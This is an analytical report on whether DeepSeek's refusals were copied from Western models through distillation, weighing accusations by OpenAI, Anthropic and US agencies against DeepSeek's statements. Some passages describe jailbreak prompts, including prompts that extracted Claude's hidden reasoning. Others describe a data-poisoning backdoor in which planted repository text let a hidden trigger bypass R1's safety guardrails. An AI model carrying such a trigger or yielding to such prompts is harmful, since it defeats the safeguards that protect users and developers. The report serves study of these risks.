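# Distillation from Western model outputs as a source of DeepSeek's safety behaviour

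## What distillation is and how it could shape DeepSeek's refusals

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and publishes their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Like other chatbots, its models often refuse when a user wants help with a fraud or a weapon. They apologise, say they cannot assist and offer something harmless instead. Since early 2025, American companies and officials have accused DeepSeek of training its models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. If the accusation is right, some of these refusals may be copied from behaviour that OpenAI or Anthropic trained into their own models, and would be poor evidence of what DeepSeek itself considers dangerous.

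However, DeepSeek could have distilled Western models on a large scale and still taught its own models to refuse by other means. The explanation depends on when in training a model learns to refuse.

### Where refusals enter training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's weights to make some continuations more probable and others less.

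The first stage of training uses general text and produces the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on its best-known reasoning model, reports that DeepSeek's V3 base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. A base model continues text and has no fixed role. Given a question about explosives, it may answer, refuse or add four more questions, because the web contains all of these. Supervised fine-tuning then turns it into an assistant by training it to imitate good answers to example requests. Developers normally introduce refusals at this stage, using examples that pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes several answers to each request, the answers are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A simple check can score sums and code, but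 safety scores usually come from a reward model, a second model that developers have trained to score answers.

For R1, DeepSeek went through these steps twice. It first fine-tuned the V3 base model on a few thousand worked examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers. The second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples. Roughly 200,000 of these were unrelated to reasoning, and some of those were reused from V3's fine-tuning set. The second round of reinforcement learning was the first to include an explicit reward for safety. This reward came from a model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts, with answers marked safe or unsafe under its guidelines. The round lasted 1,700 steps, and the rewards for general helpfulness and safety applied only in the last 400. This late stage could strengthen, reword or weaken any refusals R1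 had learned from its fine-tuning examples.

### One refusal, from teacher to student

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often use it to make a smaller model that can run on a phone (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*).

Suppose a user asks a Western model, the teacher, for an email that appears to come from a neighbour's bank and tricks her into entering her password. The teacher replies that it is sorry but cannot help with that, and offers to explain how to recognise such emails. Someone stores the request and the reply as a pair. During supervised fine-tuning, the student model receives the request and predicts the teacher's reply token by token, and training adjusts its weights to make that reply slightly more probable. One pair has almost no effect, but a few thousand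 on fraud, weapons, drugs and other topics can lead the student to refuse requests outside the set as well, often in the teacher's wording.

In symbols, let $x$ be the request, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the teacher's reply, and $c_t$ the request together with the reply up to position $t$. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid c_t)$ be the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, gives to token $a$ at that point. Sequence distillation, which works from the teacher's written answers alone, minimises

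$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t).$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's text. Logit distillation uses more: the probability $q(a \mid c_t)$ that the teacher gave to every token it might have written. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of disagreement that reaches zero only when student and teacher assign the same probabilities throughout:

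$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a} q(a \mid c_t)\, \log \frac{q(a \mid c_t)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid c_t)}.$$

In an invented example, the teacher gives the first token of the reply a probability of 0.90 for "I'm" (the start of an apology), 0.06 for "Sure" and 0.04 for "Here", while the untrained student gives them 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. If the stored reply opens with "I'm", the sequence loss at that position is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61, whatever probability the teacher gave "Sure". The divergence is about 1.17, and reducing it pulls all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the two objectives differ only by a constant, so training on a very large set of stored replies has much the same effect as reducing the divergence. A small set is a noisy sample of the teacher's behaviour. If a teacher refuses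 a borderline request one time in three, a single stored reply will probably show it complying.

A student model can be trained on a teacher's text without access to the teacher's full token probabilities (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). A company that pays for a closed model gets its text and at most a few of the top probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes text alone as the weaker but more realistic channel. In its tests, a refusal tied to a hidden trigger passed to students through the probabilities but hardly at all through text.

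In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores or corrects it. DeepSeek made this a central step for its V4 models. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes more than ten specialist models, for mathematics, coding and other fields, which DeepSeek trained itself and then merged into one student by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right).$$

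Here $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ is its weight. The student comes first in the divergence this time, so the loss is high wherever the student puts probability on text that the specialist finds unlikely. The calculation covers the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens at every position, which is practical for DeepSeek because it has the specialists' weights. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell that kind of access to their models. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families by fine-tuning them on 800,000 of R1's outputs. The word "distillation" in a DeepSeek paper is therefore not an admission that the company copied from a Western model.

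### Answers, reasoning and grades

A developer can use a teacher model's output in three ways, and each would transfer refusals to the student differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used the output of Claude, Anthropic's model, in all three ways.

The most direct route is training on answers to imitate, since a model can learn both the decision to refuse and the wording from a stored refusal. Anthropic describes an unusual case in which prompts had Claude produce "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably so that DeepSeek's models could learn to steer away from such subjects. In that case, Claude would have supplied the wording after DeepSeek chose what to avoid.

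Written reasoning also gives the student the steps that lead to the answer. Anthropic reports prompts that asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished reply. A student could learn from such material to consider possible harm before it responds, but only if some of the material dealt with harmful requests. Reasoning datasets tend to consist of mathematics and code, and the usual quality checks remove refusals. When DeepSeek assembled R1's reasoning examples from its own models' output, it sampled several answers per prompt and kept only the correct ones, so a refusal to solve an equation would have been discarded.

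Grades work without any imitation. In the form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, the model writes 16 answers to a question, each receives a score $r_i$, and training follows the relative advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to the bank email request are refusals, and the grader scores refusals 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each refusal gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each compliant answer about −0.58. Training then makes the four refusals more probable. Because the student generated those refusals itself, it would learn the grader's standard without the grader's phrases, and a search for Claude's stock wording in DeepSeek's output would not detect the influence. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written lists of criteria (rubrics), but does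 not state whether any rubric concerned safety.

### Four possible sources of a refusal

Any given DeepSeek refusal has three possible explanations besides deliberate distillation, one of which is incidental exposure. People have posted many chatbot answers online since late 2022, including apologetic refusals, and these end up in the web data used to train base models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but state that DeepSeek did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pre-training. A DeepSeek model could therefore have learned the tone of a ChatGPT refusal even if nobody at the company deliberately collected one.

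DeepSeek's own safety training is another source of its models' safety behaviour, and the reward model for R1 is the clearest case. For V4, DeepSeek (2026) states in its model card that its research team produces the question-and-answer pairs for later training "manually or automatically", and that a small portion may be based on user input. "Automatically" could mean that a model wrote the answers, but DeepSeek does not name one in the card.

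Finally, a refusal may come from a filter outside the model. The official R1 service compared each user's message with a list of keywords. If it found a match, it sent the exchange to V3 with eleven written safety standards, and V3's verdict decided whether the service withdrew the answer. Guo and colleagues put 1,120 sensitive questions to R1, half in Chinese and half in English, and counted flat refusals separately from answers that engaged with the question and gave a warning. R1 alone refused 5.6% of the time, and the filtered service refused 27.3%. When they put the questions inside jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, R1 alone refused 1.9% of the time and the filtered service 87.3%. About four in five of the service's refusals to plain questions, and nearly all of its refusals to jailbreaks, depended on the filter.

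A November 2026 entry in DeepSeek's *Change Log* still lists safety, along with web search and file input, among the functions that work with the model in its app. Researchers can avoid this safety layer by running the published weights on their own computers. Franzen (2026) notes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that weights are also available for the recent V4.1-Flash.

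These sources can also combine in a single reply. A base model may learn an apology from web text, fine-tuning on distilled answers may attach it to requests about fraud, and training with DeepSeek's reward model may then strengthen it.

### What the claim about refusals requires

"DeepSeek distilled Western models" is a claim about how the company obtained some of its training data. "DeepSeek's refusals came from distillation" is a claim about what caused a particular behaviour, and it holds only if all of the following do:

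1. DeepSeek collected outputs from a Western model.
2. It trained the model in question on them, and did not just use them for tests or for an experiment that it dropped.
3. The material included refusals of harmful requests, reasoning that led to refusals or grades that rewarded them, and DeepSeek's filtering left these in.
4. The student learned to refuse from this material.
5. The habit survived the training that came afterwards.
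6. The refusal that a tester sees comes from the model's weights, and without the distilled material it would have been absent or different.

Most of the public evidence concerns the first item. On the second, Nolan observes that OpenAI could hardly prove what DeepSeek did without DeepSeek's internal data. The third depends more on what the exchanges contained than on how many there were. Anthropic counts over 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, calls this quite small for training a language model. It may not be small for teaching refusals, since DeepSeek used only 12,000 questions about harmlessness in R1's reinforcement learning. But Anthropic lists three things that DeepSeek targeted, and refusing dangerous requests is not among them. Anthropic also considers models built by illicit distillation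 unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and if that is right, the fourth item does not hold in most cases.

If each item has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 25% chance. Inferring distillation from Western-sounding refusals is no safer, because a model can pick up such refusals through incidental exposure even if its makers distilled nothing.

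### The DeepSeek models in question

The answer may also differ from one model to the next, because DeepSeek has changed its training methods several times in two years.

- V3, December 2024. The general model whose base version also underlies R1.
- R1, January 2025. The reasoning model that made DeepSeek widely known. The R1 distilled models, built on Qwen and Llama, came out with it.
- V3.2, December 1, 2025, by the dates on DeepSeek's *Transparency* page. DeepSeek adapted its training process for V4.
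- V4, April 24, 2026, in a large version (V4-Pro) and a small one (V4-Flash). In a later update, V4-Flash-0731, DeepSeek kept the model's structure and size and redid only the training after the base model, the part in which refusals normally arise.
- V4.1-Flash, September 10, 2026. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from September 14 it would answer all requests for V4-Pro on its paid interface with this model, so tests of "V4-Pro" through that interface after the switch measure V4.1-Flash.
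- V4.1-Flash-1017, October 17, 2026. An upgrade that benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026).

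## Account records and official accusations against DeepSeek

A company that sells access to a closed model can record which account sent each request, when, from what network address and with whose payment details. It can usually also store the text of the request and the reply. Most of the accusations against DeepSeek rest on such records at OpenAI and Anthropic, which the public knows only through the two companies' descriptions. The accusations became more specific between January 2025 and October 2026. They first concerned how DeepSeek obtained the outputs, and later also named models it had allegedly trained on them.

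### The first accusations, January to April 2025

Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was "aware of and reviewing indications" of distillation by DeepSeek, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models, so such distillation would break the terms even if it were legal. The day before OpenAI's statement, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither he nor OpenAI gave the evidence in these statements.

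Press reports in January 2025 also described a joint investigation by OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service. According to the reports, the companies had blocked accounts they suspected of distillation. The bans suggest that they took the suspicion seriously, but a provider can ban an account because of the volume and pattern of its requests, without knowing what the customer did with the replies.

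In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to create R1. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to the same committee on behalf of a think tank, Mahmood (2026) says that independent reporting has corroborated such claims. But of the two articles he cites, both from January 2025, one is about OpenAI's own inquiry and the other is about Sacks's remark, so they repeat the accusation and do little to confirm it.

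Mahmood also estimates that DeepSeek's researchers probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. He bases this on DeepSeek's R1 paper, which reports that R1 was first fine-tuned on a few thousand worked examples. The paper does not attribute those examples to OpenAI, so Mahmood is assuming that they came from OpenAI's models, which is what he would need to show.

### OpenAI's memo to Congress, February 2026

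On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent the House committee a memo that described DeepSeek's conduct in more detail. OpenAI wrote that it had seen accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" whose owners were developing ways around its access restrictions, including intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. It also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to obtain the outputs of American models automatically for distillation, as The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports. Defense One (2026) quotes the memo on "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil models from OpenAI and other American developers, and Taipei Times (2026) reports that the aim was to train a successor to R1.

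The statement about code is a stronger claim than the one about accounts because it concerns DeepSeek's purpose, and it is also harder to check. A provider can see from its logs that requests arrive in an automated pattern, but it normally can't see the program on the customer's computer or what that program does with the replies. OpenAI must have inferred the purpose from the traffic or learned of it some other way.

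The memo includes OpenAI's claim, noted by Mahmood, that distillers now use its models to filter training data and simulate human feedback, as well as to write answers. In chatbot training, human raters commonly judge whether an answer is safe as well as useful. If a GPT model replaced these raters, its scores could carry some of OpenAI's standards into another company's model, even if that company stored no refusals. But OpenAI was describing distillers in general, and Mahmood does not connect the claim to DeepSeek.

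### Anthropic's account of three campaigns, February 2026

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns against Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Unlike OpenAI, it published a separate count and a list of targets for each company.

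| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts targeted | What tied the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grading answers against rubrics; "censorship-safe" answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents; coding and data analysis; computer use; computer vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
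| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; tool use and coordination | Request metadata, infrastructure and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic attributed about 1% of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek and nearly ninety times as many to MiniMax. Reports of the affair often put the 16 million figure next to DeepSeek's name, which is misleading about DeepSeek's share.

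Anthropic cites identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing as signs that one operator was spreading a single workload over many accounts. It says it traced these accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek through metadata, the technical information sent with a request. Anthropic expresses "high confidence" in all three of its attributions and says that other companies in the industry corroborated some of them, but it does not state whether DeepSeek's was one.

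This is fairly strong evidence that people at DeepSeek used Claude in a coordinated way, although only Anthropic has seen the underlying records. The count is less certain than the attribution. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so customers there go through resellers, some of which mix distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic does not explain how it decided which requests belonged to DeepSeek.

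Because there is no legal access to Claude in China, even a DeepSeek engineer who only wanted help with a program would have needed a fraudulent account, so having one is not in itself a sign of distillation. Anthropic's case depends on the content of the prompts and on their repetition. Its example, a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, would look harmless if it arrived once, but Anthropic treats it as evidence when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

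#### What the three targets involve

The prompts aimed at reasoning asked Claude to write out the steps behind a finished answer. Such text, in bulk, has no obvious common use other than training. Anthropic describes the tasks as diverse, so some may have touched on dangerous subjects. But providers screen for harmful requests, and an operator who wants to keep accounts open would do well to leave them out, so there may not have been many.

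Grading requests are more ambiguous. Anthropic states that the rubric tasks made Claude work as a reward model for reinforcement learning, but developers also use strong models as judges when they test their own systems. The provider can't tell from a request to score an answer whether the score will be used for training or evaluation.

One pass through R1's 12,000 harmlessness questions, at 16 answers each, would produce 192,000 answers to score. If Claude scored one answer per exchange, the exchanges that Anthropic counted would have been too few to cover that pass. They would have covered more of the labelling needed to train a separate reward model, since DeepSeek trained R1's safety reward model on only 106,000 prompts. If any of the rubrics concerned safety, Claude's judgement could have reached DeepSeek's models by that route in a modest number of exchanges.

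The "censorship-safe" answers are the only target that involves avoiding a request. If DeepSeek trained on them, its models may deflect political questions in Claude's phrasing even though Anthropic never trained Claude to avoid those subjects. Western wording would then not reliably show whose policy the model follows.

Refusals of harmful requests are not among the three targets, but DeepSeek could still have collected some by accident. If Claude had refused 1% of DeepSeek's prompts, a hypothetical rate, the company would have collected about 1,500 refusals, which it could have kept or deleted. Anthropic was able to examine the prompts, so it could count how many were harmful requests and how many Claude refused, but its post gives neither number.

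#### From collection to training

A provider's records end when the reply leaves its servers. They can show that DeepSeek collected outputs, and the prompts can suggest why, but the records cannot show whether DeepSeek deleted the replies, used them in an experiment or trained a released model on them. They also contain no information about what a model learned.

Anthropic could partly connect MiniMax's campaign to a particular model. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the traffic with the company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. For DeepSeek, Anthropic names no student model and gives no dates, so the exchanges could have been used to train V3.2, V4, another model or none.

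### The White House memo, April 2026

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal agencies a memo (NSTM-4) on distillation. He wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models (quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS, 2026). He did not name DeepSeek or any other company, according to Defense One.

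The memo adds the authority of the US government, but it is unclear how much new evidence supports it. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes Kratsios as writing of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Anthropic had published its figure of 24,000 accounts two months earlier, and the two numbers may have the same origin. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and help them build defences.

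A day later, the State Department sent a cable to its posts around the world that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the companies Anthropic had accused in February. The cable told diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. Its purpose was to warn other countries about the risks of using models distilled from American ones, according to GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*. DeepSeek released the preview of V4 the same day the cable was sent.

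### The joint advisory, September 2026

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a much more specific document on September 8, 2026, titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collectively extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They state that DeepSeek ran organised campaigns, aimed at reasoning and at skills in particular fields, "to train its R1 and V3 models".

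This goes beyond the collection of outputs, because it names the models that DeepSeek is supposed to have trained on them. The dates do not fit well, however. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the American models that the agencies say DeepSeek targeted:

- from Anthropic, Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1;
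- from Google, preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash;
- from OpenAI, several GPT-4 variants and GPT-5;
- from xAI, Grok 4.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025 and the other three Claude models between May and September. The Gemini previews, GPT-5 and Grok 4 also came out after R1. Only the GPT-4 variants on the list existed early enough to serve as teachers for the original V3 and R1.

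The agencies may be using "V3" and "R1" for whole families of models. DeepSeek updated both during 2025 and released V3.2 that December, late enough to have been trained on outputs from any model on the list. If the agencies meant the families, the accusation is at least possible for every listed model. But the Claude models named still would not explain the original R1's refusals. If the original R1 copied refusals from a listed model, that model was one of OpenAI's.

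DeepSeek allegedly took practical skills. SecureWorld lists legal work, rule-based tasks, written reasoning, agents' use of software functions and "supervised fine-tuning optimization". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds question answering and creative and professional writing. Neither list includes safety or refusals. Supervised fine-tuning is the item closest to safety behaviour, but it is unclear from the phrase what the training examples contained.

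Some of the advisory's detail also repeats what Anthropic had published in February, which limits its value as separate confirmation. Both documents describe MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and the prompts that ask a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* calls these jailbreak prompts, which here means that they obtain reasoning the provider meant to keep hidden, even if the subject of the prompt is harmless. The advisory adds the Gemini and Grok models, for which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have had the records.

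The agencies' only statement about the Chinese state's role is that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld observes that they offer no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's best-known efficiency claim, that V3 cost $5.6 million to train, arguing that the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. This criticism is valid only if the distillation took place, so it is not further evidence for it.

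The agencies advise providers to secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, for example by changing the style or shortening the reasoning. If providers do this, a student model trained on the altered answers may no longer share its teacher's usual phrasing, and researchers who later compare the two models' wording could miss the connection.

### The report on GPT-6 Astra, October 2026

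The most recent accusation came on October 28, 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful released model, to train their latest models. The DeepSeek model in question was V4.1-Flash-1017. A Reuters summary carried by Deccan Chronicle attributes the report to people with direct knowledge of the matter.

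Of the public accusations, this one most clearly connects a particular teacher to a particular student, and the timing is plausible. OpenAI released Astra in early September, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs*, and DeepSeek released the upgraded model on October 17. That left about six weeks, which is probably too short to train a new base model but long enough for another round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had already updated V4-Flash in July by redoing only those stages. If it did the same in October, Astra's outputs entered training in the stages where a model learns to refuse.

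The sources are anonymous, and no records accompany their statement. "Relied heavily" could mean many things, from using a large set of coding solutions to using grades for DeepSeek's own answers. Still, this model is a good place to start testing for copied refusals. Researchers could compare it with the September release of V4.1-Flash, which came out before Astra's outputs could have had much effect, and check whether this model's refusals are closer to Astra's.

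### Replies and the dispute over normal practice

DeepSeek has mostly not responded to the accusations. It did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo in February 2026 or the State Department's cable in April, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the September advisory. The main exception is a denial connected with the publication of its R1 paper in *Nature*. Silence is weak evidence either way, because a company that had broken another's terms of use would have a legal reason to say little, and so would one that merely expected American sanctions.

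The Chinese government has responded more forcefully and in general terms. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "baseless allegations" (GMA News) and "pure slander" (headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*). In September, embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the joint advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

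Chinese officials took a different position in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' output could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitment. Reuters reported the exchange in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

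The review shows that the practice is common and often open in China. In one example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in a paper how they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Such cases make it more believable that DeepSeek did something similar, but they are evidence about other organisations.

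The sources in the review disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Mahmood agrees with the official, arguing that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones with a regularity that independent invention is unlikely to produce. The same regularity could arise if Chinese developers learned from published American methods or bought comparable chips a little later. Mahmood concedes that the effect of distillation on China's progress is hard to estimate.

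This dispute is about capability, so resolving it would not establish where DeepSeek's refusals came from. DeepSeek could have learned much of its programming skill from Claude but none of its refusals, or it could have copied a few thousand refusals from Western models while gaining very little skill from them.

American companies are divided as well. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised data collection. The signatories described distillation as an essential and widespread technique, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Microsoft signed after it had reportedly investigated suspected distillers with OpenAI. The two positions are compatible, because the accusers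 also accept the technique. Anthropic calls it legitimate and widely used. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios praised "legitimate AI distillation" on the day of Nvidia's letter and condemned only the covert, large-scale kind. The accusers object to the breach of terms and the concealment, neither of which affects what a student model learns from a given set of answers.

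Nobody has tested the evidence in court. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that the American companies chose lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit might have forced DeepSeek to disclose training data, which would show far more than the American companies' account records.

### The claim that distilled models lose their safeguards

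Anthropic also writes that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, so that dangerous capabilities spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". OpenAI has made a similar argument. The State Department went further in its cable, alleging that the campaigns "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models.

In Anthropic's version, the safeguards may fail to pass from teacher to student, for instance because the student's developer collected only coding and reasoning outputs. The State Department instead alleges deliberate removal, which would require DeepSeek to have had the safeguards in some form. The White House and the State Department also complain that distillers undo mechanisms that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". This complaint concerns political bias, and a model could lose its neutrality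 while still refusing to help with weapons.

"Safeguards" can mean both the refusals Claude is trained to give and Anthropic's measures outside the model, such as programs that screen requests and staff who close accounts. A model distilled from Claude's answers can learn refusals if the answers contain them, but it cannot learn the outside measures, because they are not in the text. The statement that a distilled model lacks Claude's safeguards may therefore be true of the outside measures but false of the refusals.

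Anthropic cites no test of a DeepSeek model to support the claim, and the State Department's cable, as reported, contains none either. Mahmood describes a Western researcher who planted manipulated text in public code repositories, from which DeepSeek later collected training data. The researcher could then use a hidden trigger to bypass R1's safety guardrails, which indicates that R1 was not released with every protection removed. The episode also suggests that text from the open web can alter a model's safety behaviour without any decision by its developer, which makes incidental exposure a more plausible alternative explanation to distillation.

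Both companies have a commercial interest in this claim. DeepSeek gives away models that compete with theirs, and a customer who believes such models are unsafe has a reason to pay for Claude or GPT. Anthropic also has a political interest, since it has long favoured limits on exporting advanced chips to China and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has an opposing interest. These interests don't make Anthropic's account records false, and a company that invented an attribution to named researchers would risk a good deal if it were found out. The claim about safeguards deserves more doubt than the records do, because Anthropic could observe DeepSeek's requests but had to predict what the resulting models would be like.

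An accuser who holds that DeepSeek took its abilities from Claude and lost the safeguards in the process cannot also credit Claude with DeepSeek's remaining refusals, unless some safeguards transfer more easily than others.

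## What DeepSeek says about its training data and safety training

DeepSeek replied most directly to the accusations when its R1 paper appeared in *Nature* on September 17, 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company's researchers told peer reviewers that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had incidentally learned from AI-written material in its web training text.

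### What the denial covers

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the paper, DeepSeek states that it trained V3's base model "without incorporating any synthetic data", meaning text that a model wrote for use in training. It concedes that the model may have gained knowledge indirectly from OpenAI answers on some web pages, but it does not mention refusals or estimate how many pages contained such answers.

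DeepSeek's denial about R1 covers only OpenAI and only reasoning examples. It would still be true if DeepSeek had trained R1 on text from Claude or Gemini. Of the roughly 805,000 examples in R1's second round of fine-tuning, about 75% were mathematics or code, and another 22% were "general" requests such as creative writing, open-ended questions and role-play. A refusal to write a fraudulent email would belong with the general requests, and the denial, as reported, does not extend to ordinary chat answers. It also does not rule out having another model grade R1's answers, which involves no copied examples. It cannot cover later models, because DeepSeek made it 13 months before releasing V4.1-Flash-1017, the model it allegedly trained on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra.

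Two outside researchers found the denial largely credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that it was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But he said other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggest that DeepSeek's recipe works well enough without such examples. Copied reasoning is therefore not needed to explain R1's skill at mathematics. This evidence has little bearing on R1's refusals, because the recipe rewards correct solutions to problems.

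### Who wrote R1's training data

DeepSeek has not published the data, but the R1 supplement and the main paper describe how the company produced most of it. DeepSeek used its own models for much of this work, including R1-Zero, an experimental model it trained from the V3 base using only reinforcement learning.

| Material | Amount | Who or what wrote it | Who or what checked or labelled it |
|---|---|---|---|
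| First reasoning examples | Thousands | R1-Zero; human annotators, V3 and an unnamed language model reworded them | Automatic rules and human annotators |
| Later reasoning examples | About 600,000 | An intermediate version of R1 | Automatic rules and V3 |
| Examples unrelated to reasoning | About 200,000 | Partly reused from V3's fine-tuning set; V3 added reasoning to some | Human annotators checked the added reasoning |
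| Pairs of answers for the helpfulness reward model | 66,000 | Not stated | V3, which judged each pair four times |
| Answers for the safety reward model | 106,000 prompts | An unnamed model or models | Not stated |

DeepSeek's account of the few thousand examples used to start R1's training contradicts Mahmood's assumption that they came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek reports that it sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each problem, kept the correct and readable ones, and used V3 to tidy up the language. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model imitated their versions to produce more. DeepSeek does not name that model, although it names V3 for similar work a few paragraphs later.

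The third row of the table matters most for refusals, because the R1 paper does not identify who wrote the answers reused from V3. It lists writing, factual questions, translation and "self-cognition" (presumably questions about the model itself) as examples of this material. Safety is not among them, but the list is not meant to be complete. If V3's set contained refusals, R1 could have learned to refuse from them. An earlier DeepSeek model may have written them, as DeepSeek's models wrote much of the other data, but that would leave open where that model learned to refuse.

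### The safety reward and its limits

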